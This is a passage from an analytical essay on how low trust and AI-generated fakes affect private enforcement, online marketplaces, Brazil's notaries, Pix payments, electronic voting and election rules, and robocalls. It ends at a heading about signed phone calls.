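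American opinion in 2026 closely resembles Aghion's paradox. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to use it responsibly. Yet in another survey, reported in *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026), nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both surveys are accurate, at least three in ten Americans want more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well.

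Differences between countries fit the model less well. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Support for regulating AI was strong everywhere, but higher in the United Kingdom than in Brazil, where far fewer people trust strangers. Brazilians also slightly preferred that technology companies write the rules, while Britons, Germans and Americans preferred the government. Seven countries are too few to refute the model, and a question about AI in general may not reveal what people want done about fakes. Still, the results suggest that people in a low-trust country won't always turn to the state, especially if they doubt that it understands the technology.

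The opportunity for corruption also depends on the kind of rule. A duty to label deepfakes and certain other AI-generated material, like the one the European Union has applied since August 2026, gives corrupt officials relatively few decisions to sell. A law that lets officials decide which videos are fake gives them much more power. A corrupt minister caught on camera could then not only call the recording a deepfake but also have it taken down.

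## Merchants, diamond dealers and online marketplaces: private enforcement

People who have little trust in strangers or the state can still trade if they punish cheats themselves, usually by refusing to deal with them again. This private enforcement supports much of the diamond business, and shopping websites have adapted it for people who will never meet. It works only if a cheat stands to lose more in future business than he gains by cheating, and if other traders hear what he did from a source they believe. AI fakes mainly threaten the second condition.

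### The agent overseas

The economic historian Avner Greif based the best-known account of private enforcement on letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt could avoid the voyage to Sicily by having an agent there sell his flax. But the agent could report a lower price than he got and keep the difference, and the merchant would struggle to prove it.

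Suppose the agent could earn 20 dinars a year in other work, and that cheating once would bring him 120 dinars more than a year of honest service. If he stays honest, each year there is an 80% chance that he will still be in business the next. He can then expect 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more years of work. Honesty pays if

(wage − 20) × 4 ≥ 120

so the merchant must pay him at least 50 dinars a year. In general, what the agent earns above his next-best job, multiplied by the number of years he can expect to keep earning it, has to match the gain from cheating once.

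This assumes that no merchant will ever hire a cheat again. If only the victim refuses, and someone else hires the agent after two years, the agent loses just 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44 expected years of good wages. The merchant then has to pay him about 103 dinars to keep him honest. If the agent's work is worth 90 dinars to the merchant, the trade happens only if merchants boycott cheats collectively.

Greif argues that self-interest leads merchants to boycott an agent who has cheated someone else. An agent with a clean record stands to lose both his current job and his good name if he cheats. A known cheat has already lost his good name, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

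Greif cites an agent in Jerusalem whom traders stopped using in about 1055, after word spread that he had embezzled. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call his interpretation untenable. They argue that none of his examples shows a coalition at work, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some of the traders benefited from a network of trusted associates. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif had replied to an earlier version of their paper. He counted evidence across all the available sources, concluded that the law played only a marginal role in dealings with distant agents, and objected that many of the lawsuits his critics cited had nothing to do with trade.

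Both sides agree that reputation mattered, but they disagree about whether the whole community punished cheats and how much enforcement also depended on the courts. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the Maghribi traders are weak evidence that a boycott can replace courts altogether.

### The diamond dealers of New York

The diamond trade is easier to study, because its members could explain their rules. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how dealers in New York closed a sale with a handshake and the words "mazel and broche", a wish for luck and blessing. Buyers often took the stones away and paid 30 or 60 days later. The economist Lee Benham notes in a book review for the Independent Institute that a pound of diamonds can be worth more than $30 million. Diamonds are also hard to trace, so a buyer who doesn't want to pay can leave the country with them.

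About 2,000 dealers belonged to the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which handled broken promises in this way:

1. Before admitting a dealer, the club put up his photograph for ten days so that members could object. New members were on probation for two years.
2. Every member signed an agreement to bring disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators and not to court.
3. The parties first had to try conciliation. Members brought about 150 disputes a year, and some 85% ended at this stage.
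4. If a dispute went to judgment and the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret.
5. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club posted the judgment with his picture and informed the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of 20.

A dealer who lost a case could therefore still save his reputation by paying. Speed also mattered, because a New York court could take three years, and a dealer waiting that long for his money might default on his own debts.

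The club also punished false reports. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made him apologize publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

Greif's condition doesn't cover an agent about to retire, who has no future business to lose. Richman explains in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts* that diamond families solve this problem by passing their reputations on, so a dealer has a reason to be honest even in his last sale. Benham adds that an Orthodox Jewish dealer who cheats can also ruin his children's careers and marriage prospects. A fairly poor man carrying millions of dollars' worth of stones replied "Where would I go?" when Richman asked why he didn't run off with them.

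New York courts upheld the club's arbitration agreement and could enforce its arbitrators' awards, but winners rarely needed the courts' help. Dealers outside the club also seldom sued one another. Bernstein concludes that fear for their reputations kept most dealers honest. She relied partly on what dealers told her, and they had some reason to make their trade look good.

### What weakened the system

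Even in 1992, younger dealers, who knew their partners less well, were putting more in writing. The trade then outgrew the families who had run it. Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, describes how Jains from Palanpur, a small town in Gujarat, built a cutting industry in India that polishes nine out of ten of the world's diamonds. The Jains had tight family networks, so private enforcement worked well among them. Dealing between Jains and Orthodox Jews was harder, because neither community's leaders can shame members of the other. Each community therefore has to discipline its own members for cheating outsiders. Richman expected this to get harder as the communities grew and their members knew each other less well.

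*An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) describes how trust among the diamond merchants eroded and how they lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. The trade magazine JCK reports one attempt to restore that confidence, a policy that a retired Israeli judge preside over disputes worth $400,000 or more. A lawyer quoted in the magazine thinks the New York club has restored its tribunal's credibility, so the decline may not be permanent.

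Better courts can also undermine a community's threats. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which communities and courts suit different kinds of deal, but having courts makes community enforcement less effective. One likely reason is that a trader expelled by his community can still do business elsewhere under a written contract.

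### Protection for sale in Sicily

Where traders have neither a close community nor a reliable court, someone may sell them enforcement. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that this is the mafia's main business. A cattle breeder told him that when a butcher comes to buy an animal, each man expects the other to cheat, so they bring in a third man whom both fear. Each pays him a share of the price to guarantee the deal.

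The sale goes through, much as it would with an escrow agent, but a mafioso enforces the deal with violence, and his customers cannot safely take their business elsewhere. He also profits from distrust, because butchers and breeders who trusted one another would stop paying him. It therefore suits him to protect only those who pay and leave the rest to be cheated. On Gambetta's account, the mafia helps to preserve the distrust that created demand for it.

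Many Sicilians pay the mafia mainly so that it will leave them alone, so it is hard to know how much real protection they get for their money. The total cost of organized crime seems to be very high. The economist Paolo Pinotti estimated in 2015 that it made incomes per person in two other southern regions, Apulia and Basilicata, 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. That figure covers everything organized crime does, not just its guarantees.

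### How Alipay's escrow works

Online marketplaces sell a peaceful version of the same service. When the Chinese marketplace Taobao opened in 2003, buyers did not want to pay before they had the goods and sellers did not want to ship before they had the money. Few Chinese people trust someone they are meeting for the first time, whatever they say about "most people". Taobao's owner, Alibaba, responded with Alipay, which held the money in between:

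1. The buyer pays Alipay.
2. Alipay tells the seller that it has the money.
3. The seller ships the goods.
4. The buyer inspects them and confirms that they are as described.
5. Alipay pays the seller. If the buyer neither confirms nor complains within a set time, it pays the seller anyway.
6. If the buyer complains, Alipay keeps the money until the two sides agree or the platform decides who is right.

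In the first such sale, in October 2003, a buyer in Xi'an paid 750 yuan for a used camera from a Chinese student in Japan, and the two had to trust Alipay but not each other.

When the café owner who wants a used espresso machine thought one seller in ten was dishonest, she expected to lose €20 by paying in advance. With escrow, she gets her money back from a dishonest seller and still gains €100 from an honest one, so her expected gain is 0.90 × €100 = €90 before fees. But that gain depends on the sixth step. If the machine arrives broken and the seller denies it, someone at the platform has to decide whom to believe, usually from photographs and messages.

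### Ratings and how sellers game them

Online buyers can learn a stranger's reputation from ratings, as the Maghribi traders did from gossip. After a sale the buyer scores the seller, and future buyers can see the average. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matching lots of vintage postcards under his own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record. A seller who cheats risks losing that premium on later sales.

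Sellers have found many ways around this. Some with a bad record open a new account. On eBay, sellers used to answer a negative rating with one of their own, which scared buyers out of complaining, until eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings in 2008. Others buy good reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups and refunded the purchase in return for five stars. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. When they stopped, sales fell and one-star reviews multiplied, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the bought reviews, but took more than three months on average to do so.

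AI removes the need to find a person to write each review. Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, analysed nearly 30,000 reviews of Amazon bestsellers in 2025 and judged about 3% of them AI-written. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the rest. Over nine in ten of the AI-written reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label, so the label does little to screen them out, though some must have come from real customers who wanted help with their writing. The United States banned buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, in October 2024, and Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025.

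### Forged pictures of damage

Fake reviews distort a seller's record gradually, but a fake photograph can decide a single dispute. In three cases from 2025, buyers, sellers and couriers all apparently tried using fake photographs.

In November a woman who sells live crabs on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, received pictures and videos from a customer whose crabs had supposedly arrived dead. *Wired* reported that she became suspicious because her family had farmed crabs for 30 years and the legs looked wrong. The numbers of male and female crabs also changed from one video to the next. The police concluded that the customer had fabricated the videos and detained the customer for eight days.

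In the other two cases, the person accused was providing the service. In August *The Guardian* described an Airbnb host in Manhattan who claimed more than £12,000 from a guest for damage, including a cracked table. The guest pointed out that the crack differed between photographs and said the host had manipulated them, perhaps with AI. Airbnb first told her to pay £5,314. After the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb apologized, refunded her whole stay and warned the host. At the end of December a customer in Austin accused a DoorDash driver of submitting an AI-generated picture of food on his doorstep instead of delivering it. DoorDash banned the driver and compensated the customer, according to *TechCrunch*.

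In all three cases the victim noticed something odd and complained. Nobody knows how many forgeries have succeeded, and newer image generators make fewer mistakes. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that benefits if the problem looks serious, estimated that refund claims with AI-altered images rose by more than 15% during 2025. A platform can protect sellers by requiring buyers to return damaged goods, but this adds postage costs and is impractical for goods such as dead crabs.

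### Outsiders, fees and power

Private enforcement keeps out people who might be honest. A visiting dealer could enter the New York club's trading hall only if a member introduced him and guaranteed his debts, and the member could collect 1% of every deal the visitor made there. Private enforcement also limits insiders, who can deal only with people their network can vouch for. Richman quotes an Indian dealer who said his business had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp.

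A trade group that can exclude cheats can also exclude competitors. In the early 1980s the New York club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in public. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a price list, which made it easier for buyers to compare offers. He went to court, and the club settled and took him back. *Contracts & Cartels* points out that when merchants jointly punish someone for breaking a contract, it looks much like a group boycott, which competition law normally forbids. But banning all such boycotts would hurt honest traders where the courts don't work.

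Online marketplaces have a great advantage over a diamond club because they let in nearly everyone, but they charge for access. Amazon takes 15% of the price in most categories. At that rate, the fee on the espresso machine would be €165. That is most of the €200 of value the sale creates, and nearly three times the €60 the café owner would pay for her own inspection and escrow. Sellers find it hard to leave because they can't take their ratings with them. In 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms.

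### Why safe relationships can leave trust low

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi identified a less visible drawback. He distinguished trust from assurance, the expectation that a partner will behave because cheating would hurt the partner himself. A diamond dealer who hands stones to his cousin may be relying entirely on assurance. He never has to judge a stranger's character, so he gets no practice at it and has little reason to think well of outsiders.

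Yamagishi used this to explain why Japan, known for its loyal business relationships, had less generalized trust than the United States. In surveys from the late 1970s, 47% of Americans but only 26% of Japanese said most people could be trusted. In an experiment he published in 1988, players chose how much money to give to their group. Americans gave more than Japanese when nobody could punish the selfish, but the difference disappeared when players could pay to have the least generous member fined. The Japanese players seem to have been just as willing to cooperate as the Americans, as long as selfish players could be punished.

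The survey gap has since nearly closed, with the United States at 37% and Japan at about 34%. Either close relationships do not keep trust low permanently or Japanese business has become more open. The theory also fits some kinds of private enforcement better than others. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust*, simulated an online market and found that reputation systems could strengthen people's trust in others, while contracts and repeated dealing with the same partner did not. People who had just recalled their own eBay scores also became more trusting. A rating system, unlike a closed circle, exposes its users to many strangers, most of whom turn out to be honest. If AI fakes pushed people from open marketplaces back to partners they already knew, generalized trust could fall further.

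### Believable reports of who cheated

All these arrangements, including the mafioso's, fail if nobody can tell who cheated. If the merchants in the Maghribi example disbelieved half of all true reports, as people might if forgeries were common, a cheat would lose on average two of his four future years of work instead of all four. The wage that keeps an agent honest would then rise from 50 dinars to 80.

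Suppose forged accusations also cause merchants to boycott one honest agent in ten each year. An honest agent can now expect only about 2.6 more years of work, and cheating raises his risk of a boycott from 10% to 50%, rather than from zero to 100%. The wage needed to keep him honest is then 125 dinars. Merchants will not hire an agent whose work is worth only 90, even if he has no wish to steal.

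Favorable reports about a trader are as easy to forge as unfavorable ones. National Jeweler's *12 Charged in $9M Diamond District Scam* (2017) describes a group whom American prosecutors accused of cheating diamond dealers out of more than $9 million, partly with false references and forged documents. The dealers had checked the buyers' reputations, as private enforcement requires. Such a scheme needed accomplices in 2017, but AI can now produce the letters and a referee's voice on the telephone, just as it produces tailored applications on Freelancer.com.

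Close-knit communities are probably the best protected against AI fakes. The diamond club's arbitrators could look at the stone, and dealers could ask people they had known for years about a newcomer. A marketplace that settles disputes from uploaded photographs is much more exposed, though it can detect patterns that no arbitrator could, such as one customer claiming refunds from thirty sellers. The club could make a false accuser pay $50,000 because he wanted to keep trading there under his own name. A marketplace can deter forgers in the same way only if it knows who they are and can keep them from opening new accounts.

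## Brazil: running a large democracy with very little trust

Brazil has more than 210 million people and one of the world's dozen largest economies, but only about 7% of Brazilians say most people can be trusted. Brazilians pay, sign contracts and vote through institutions that verify identities and keep records, so nobody has to take a stranger's word. This works well for moving money and counting votes, but it has done much less to make loans cheap or stop fraud. In the October 2026 election, the losing candidate attacked a judge's decision rather than the voting machines.

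### How low trust is, and why

The 7% comes from the World Values Survey, which last covered Brazil in 2018. Latinobarómetro, a regional poll, found about 5% in 2020. Brazilians are also unusually wary of people they know, so relying on friends and relatives makes up for low trust in strangers less than it does in most low-trust countries.

The usual explanation for Brazil's low trust is inequality. Eric Uslaner argues that people trust each other less when rich and poor have little in common, and Brazil is among the most unequal countries in the world. It was also the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888. Inequality fell markedly between 2001 and 2014 and trust did not rise. Inequality could still be the cause, because Uslaner thinks people form their trust in childhood, so a change would take decades to show.

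Crime is a more immediate reason for Brazilians to be cautious. The Brazilian Forum on Public Security counted 44,127 violent deaths in 2024, or about 21 per 100,000 people. The corruption scandals that began in 2014 probably matter less, because trust was already this low in the 1990s.

### What a notary's stamp proves

Brazil has about 13,000 *cartórios*, private offices that the state licenses to authenticate documents and keep public records. Suppose the café owner signs a lease in São Paulo. She leaves a specimen signature at a *cartório*, and a clerk checks the signature on the lease against it and adds a numbered seal. For riskier deals, such as car sales, the seller has to sign in front of the clerk. A house sale usually needs a notary's deed, and the buyer becomes the owner only when a registry office records the deed.

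A stamp on a signature costs roughly 10 to 25 reais in São Paulo (a real was worth a little under 20 US cents in 2025). All the offices together take in more than R$20 billion a year, or about 0.2% of national income, and pass part of it on to the state. People also spend time queuing.

The stamp proves who signed the lease, but not that the tenant will pay the rent. Many landlords therefore also ask for a guarantor who owns property. The guarantor is usually a relative or friend of the tenant, so the lease again depends on particularized trust. A tenant who has nobody to ask can buy insurance instead.

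The offices can also certify false documents. Land thieves have long registered forged titles to public forest, sometimes with an official's help, and in 2010 the council that oversees Brazil's courts cancelled more than 5,000 land registrations in the state of Pará alone. Since 2020 people have been able to sign before a notary by video call, which saves a trip but exposes the notary to deepfakes. The government's free signature service, gov.br, checks users' faces, and in 2025 the federal police raided a group suspected of altering faces to get past that check and take over other people's accounts.

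### Instant payments and the money that doesn't come back

Pix is an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020. The payer enters the recipient's phone number, tax number or another key, sees the recipient's name and confirms. The money arrives within seconds at any hour. In 2024 Brazilians made about 64 billion Pix payments worth R$26.5 trillion. Individuals pay nothing, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements calculated in 2022 that a Pix payment cost merchants 0.22% of the sale on average, compared with more than 1% for a debit card and 2.2% for a credit card.

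A seller who takes Pix no longer has to worry that a cheque will bounce, but the buyer's money is gone before the goods arrive. Alipay's escrow instead protects the buyer by holding the payment until the goods are delivered.

Victims of fraud can use a recovery procedure that the central bank introduced in 2021:

1. The victim reports the payment to her bank within 80 days.
2. Her bank alerts the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account.
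3. The two banks have seven days to decide whether it was fraud.
4. If they agree that it was, the recipient's bank sends back what it froze.

Fraudsters usually empty the account within minutes, so victims used to recover less than a tenth of the money they claimed. Since February 2026, banks have also had to trace the money through the accounts it moved to next. The procedure doesn't cover ordinary disputes, so if the café owner pays by Pix for an espresso machine that arrives broken, she has to sue.

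Pix fraud caused R$4.9 billion in losses in 2024, 70% more than the year before, according to central bank figures. That is still less than 20 centavos for every R$1,000 sent. The rate must be higher for payments to strangers, because the total sent includes large transfers between firms and between people's own accounts, and because some victims never report their losses.

The central bank has also deliberately made Pix less convenient. After a wave of kidnappings in which robbers forced victims to send money, it capped most night-time transfers between individuals at R$1,000. It later limited how much people can send from a phone they haven't registered. Technical safeguards still depend on honest staff. In 2025, thieves took more than R$500 million from financial institutions' Pix accounts after an employee of a software supplier sold them his password.

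### Counting votes without trusting the counters

Brazilians used to vote on paper, and counting clerks could change the result. In 1994 fraud was so widespread in Rio de Janeiro that the electoral court annulled the vote for deputies and held it again. Electronic machines arrived in 1996 and covered the whole country by 2000. They let people check the count in several steps:

1. Before the election, parties and universities can inspect the software, which the electoral court then seals with a digital signature.
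2. On the morning of the vote, each machine prints a slip showing that it holds no votes.
3. Voters identify themselves, usually with a fingerprint, then type a candidate's number and confirm the photograph that appears.
4. When voting ends, the machine prints its totals. Staff post a copy at the polling station and give others to party observers.
5. Anyone can compare that slip with the figures the court publishes online.

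A party with enough observers can therefore add up the result itself. A forged picture of a slip would do little damage, because real slips carry a digitally signed code.

The machines also reduced blank and spoiled votes, a benefit few people expected. In 1998, only towns with more than 40,500 registered voters had the machines. The economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found that the share of such votes was about 12 percentage points lower just above that threshold than just below it, mainly because people who read poorly could now vote correctly. States where more people used the machines went on to spend more on health care, and poorer mothers there had fewer underweight babies.

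The slips cannot prove that a machine recorded each vote as the voter typed it, and there are no paper ballots to recount. The court tests a sample of machines with a mock election on election day. Outside experts have found flaws. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Diego Aranha worked out the order in which a machine had received its votes, which could have revealed how people voted. The court fixed the fault. Congress voted on adding a paper record in 2021, but supporters fell well short of the three-fifths majority they needed.

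Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, told foreign ambassadors, without evidence of fraud, that Brazil's electronic voting machines were unsafe. When he narrowly lost the 2022 runoff, his party asked the electoral court to throw out that round's votes from older machines. It did not challenge the first round, in which voters had used the same machines to elect its members of Congress. The court refused and fined the party R$22.9 million. In January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

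Most Brazilians did not share his doubts. In a Datafolha poll in July 2022, 79% said they trusted the machines at least a little. Evidently, people who distrust one another can still trust a count they can check.

### The court's rules on AI

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organizes national elections, writes detailed rules for campaigns and judges disputes about them. Three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Court. The TSE first regulated synthetic media in 2024 and tightened those rules in March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755*.

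| Subject | Since | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2024 | Campaigns must say that material is artificial and which technology they used |
| Deepfakes | 2024 | Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate; offenders can lose their candidacy or office |
| Last days | 2026 | Nobody may post new AI content showing a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label |
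| Copies | 2026 | Platforms that know of a removal order must also take down copies, without a new order |
| Voting machines | 2026 | Platforms must remove false or technically unproven claims that discredit the machines, without waiting for a judge |
| Proof | 2026 | A judge may make the person who posted something show how they used AI and that the information is true |
| Chatbots | 2026 | AI services may not recommend or rank candidates, even if a user asks |

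Platforms share legal responsibility if they fail to act at once. When they remove a post about the machines, they must explain why and allow an appeal. The person who posted it can also ask a judge to restore it, but must show that it was lawful.

The rules exempt messages that individuals send privately or within closed groups. This leaves a large gap, because much political material in Brazil travels through WhatsApp. The court has the least control over these messages, and they are also where journalists and rival candidates are least likely to see a fake.

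The ban on new AI content in the last days of a campaign addresses a real problem. Two days before São Paulo's 2024 mayoral vote, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a medical report saying that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used cocaine. The doctor whose signature it carried was dead, and police experts soon found that the signature was false. Marçal came third, less than one point behind Boulos. Nobody can tell whether the fake won or lost him votes. The report was an ordinary forged document, so the 2026 ban on AI images and voices would not have covered it, although Brazil's rules against false claims did.

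Marçal had also held contests that paid supporters for spreading clips of him. The 2026 rules state explicitly that such contests are illegal. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) notes that several civil society organizations had proposed this change and that it doesn't restrict spontaneous posts.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 campaign

The best-known deepfake of 2026 probably deceived few people. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. On 25 July he appeared at his party's convention as an AI-generated avatar with a synthetic voice and endorsed his son Flávio for president (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*). The avatar let him campaign despite a ban on communicating, according to *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

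The court voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. It reasoned that the video was for a private party event before his candidacy was official, not a public advertisement (Savarese, *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes after case involving*, 2026). The court also decided that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and that the ban applies only to electoral advertising (Meio News, *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake*, 2026).

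This came five weeks before the first round, when the answer could affect more than 50 pending cases. Some concerned videos that faked endorsements or reported polls nobody had taken, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Campaigns had spent months guessing what the rules allowed. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the election lawyers Coura, de Liz and Gomes had criticized the rules for treating similar material differently. AI can now create from scratch what a forger once made by altering a real video, so the old distinction between deepfakes and other synthetic content no longer works well.

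The judges also had to separate lies from opinions. In a unanimous decision of 14 August about AI content, TSE (2026) held that calling a rival names or linking him to something unpopular is political criticism, while accusing him of a specific act needs some basis in fact. The test is sensible, but a satirical video can easily mix such criticism with a specific accusation.

There seems to be no published estimate of how fakes affected the vote. Fifty cases is a small number for a country this size, though it leaves out any that went unreported or stayed in private groups. Fakes could hardly have lowered generalized trust much, because it was already so low.

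### Two extra hours of voting

Flávio Bolsonaro led President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by about 47% to 45% in the first round on 4 October. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognize the result and called for the election to be annulled.

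His complaint was about extended voting hours. MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case for annulling* (2026) reports that Cristiano Zanin, a Supreme Court judge who had once been Lula's lawyer, extended voting until 7 p.m. He issued the order at 5:01 p.m., a minute after polls were due to close. Lula's coalition had asked for it because of a shortage of buses in cities such as Salvador and São Paulo. Bolsonaro's campaign had also asked for more time in places hit by floods and power cuts. The order covered only polling stations that were still open.

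The extra votes could not have changed the result. Lula won by 4.4 million votes, and Sputnik Brasil's *TSE confirma que menos de 35 mil votos foram registrados durante prorrogação* (2026) reports that the court counted 34,393 votes cast after 5 p.m. The president of the electoral court, Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, rejected the argument the next day. Jornal de Brasília's *O próprio PL inviabilizou pedido de anulação da eleição. Entenda* (2026) argues that a deputy from Bolsonaro's own party had undermined the request while voting was still going on.

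Still, electoral officials admitted "difficulties" and said no such extension had happened before, according to Europa Press' *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales y anuncia que pedirá la anulación* (2026). Donald Trump also questioned Lula's victory. At the end of October, the two campaigns still had 18 cases against each other before the court, and some could last for years, according to Veja's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026).

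The loser had little to dispute in the machines' results, so he turned to a decision that depended on one man, Zanin. Zanin may have had good reasons, but a voter who suspected him could not check them the way she could check a slip on a polling station door.

### Protecting the vote or policing speech

The court's defenders say that somebody had to act. Itabira Online points out that Congress had passed no general law on social media or AI when the court adopted its 2024 rules, and quotes a broadcasters' association that welcomed the court's initiative. Defenders can also point to January 2023, when false claims about the voting machines ended in a riot. The court is proud of its rules' strictness, which one of its judges, Dias Toffoli, stressed at a seminar in the Dominican Republic, according to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

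Critics object that the electoral court writes the rules, enforces them and hears the complaints. The Supreme Court can overrule it, but three judges sit on both courts. Critics also cite an October 2022 decision in which the electoral court barred a production company from releasing a documentary about the stabbing of Jair Bolsonaro until after the runoff, though the judges had not seen the film. Cármen Lúcia, one of the four judges who voted for the ban, called the situation exceptional and said that censorship could not return to Brazil.

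The 2026 rules partly respond to such criticism. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judges allowed spontaneous political expression in universities and schools before the campaign, to avoid the censorship of earlier elections. Judges who suspend an account must now say for how long. But the rules also restrict speech by requiring platforms to remove unproven claims about the voting machines. A platform risks liability if it leaves a post up and very little if it takes one down, so it will probably remove some true claims. Someone who notices a real fault, as Aranha did, may need to discuss it publicly before he can prove it.

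The court doesn't simply favour one side. It didn't penalize Flávio Bolsonaro over the avatar, and a judge his father had appointed defended Lula's victory. Even so, Terra's *Prorrogação da votação é ápice de eleição marcada por protagonismo de TSE* (2026) presents the extension as the high point of an election in which the two courts played a leading part. The case for having the court organize elections is strong, because its counts are open to anyone, but the case for having it judge what people may say is weaker. Nobody has measured how much harm the removals prevented, and Brazilians who disagree with a ruling have few independent places to appeal.

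### What verification doesn't buy

Proof of identity does little to ensure that people keep long-term promises, such as repaying a loan. In late 2025 Brazil's central bank set its main interest rate at 15%, but households paid an average of about 58% a year on new loans at market rates. Taxes and limited competition between banks explain part of the gap, and weak enforcement of debts explains some of the rest. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that creditors of an insolvent Brazilian firm recovered 18 cents on the dollar, compared with about 70 in rich countries.

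Credit is much cheaper when the lender doesn't have to rely on the borrower to repay. Pensioners can let a bank take repayments directly from their pensions, and in 2025 the government capped interest on these loans at 1.85% a month, or about 25% a year. But direct deductions can also be abused. In April 2025, investigators revealed that associations had taken billions of reais in membership fees from pensions, in many cases without the pensioner's permission.

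Fraud is still common in Brazil despite these substitutes for trust. Police recorded almost 2.2 million frauds in 2024, roughly five times as many as in 2018. Instant payments and cheap phone calls probably made fraud easier, but part of the increase may be because victims can now report it online more easily.

Distrust also limits small firms. An owner who cannot trust a manager with the till will find it hard to open a second shop, and Pix only lets her see the takings sooner. Brazil also gives firms a reason to stay small by taxing small ones more lightly. When people can't settle disputes themselves, they turn to the courts, which cost 1.2% of national income in 2023, six times as much as the notaries, and had a backlog of about 84 million cases. Much of the courts' work, such as criminal trials and tax claims, would exist in a trusting country too.

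### How fast a richer country could copy it

A rich country that lost trust could build a payment system like Pix quickly. Brazil's central bank took about two years to develop Pix, which succeeded partly because large banks had to join. Many rich countries already have instant payments, and some protect fraud victims better than Brazil, where banks return only the money they can find. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost.

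Identity checks would take longer to introduce. Brazil began collecting voters' fingerprints in 2008 and had not reached everyone by 2024. The United Kingdom and the United States have no compulsory national identity card, and many of their citizens would oppose one.

Courts are the hardest part to copy, but most rich countries already have better ones than Brazil. Cross-country evidence suggests that trust matters less for growth where institutions are strong, so a rich country would be unlikely to end up with Brazilian interest rates just because its citizens became suspicious of strangers. The greater risk is that one side would reject the judge if an election came down to an emergency ruling. Flávio Bolsonaro exploited this risk in Brazil, which has had an electoral court since 1932 but has still not reached the point where both sides accept the judge.

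## Signed calls and labelled images: proving who is speaking

Most Americans no longer answer calls from numbers they don't know, because so many of those calls are automated sales pitches or scams. Since 2021 phone companies have had to sign calls digitally to show where they come from. Just over half of calls now arrive signed, but the number of automated calls has hardly changed, and many fraudulent ones carry the highest grade of signature. The system's main weakness is that a signature can show who sent something but not whether it is true, and newer schemes for photographs and online accounts have the same weakness.

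### How the telephone lost its users

A robocall plays a recorded or computer-generated message. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 30 billion of them in 2017 and 58 billion in 2019. Robocalls cost almost nothing to make, and callers could display any number, a trick called spoofing. By July 2020, only 19% of American adults generally answered calls from unknown numbers, according to a Pew survey. Another 67% waited to see if the caller left a message, and 14% ignored any message too.

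Suppose the café owner gets ten calls a day from unknown numbers. Four are from suppliers or customers and are worth €5 each to her. The other six are nuisance calls that each waste €1 of her time. Answering them all gains her 4 × 5 − 6 × 1 = €14 a day. If scammers add 20 calls, answering them all costs her €6 a day (4 × 5 − 26 × 1 = −6), so she stops answering, and the suppliers and customers can no longer reach her. In 2020, many of the callers who couldn't get through were health workers trying to trace Covid infections.

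This distrust doesn't seem to have spread far beyond the telephone, since Americans' trust in strangers has declined only slowly. People can apparently give up on one way of communicating without thinking much worse of strangers in general.

### How a phone company signs a call

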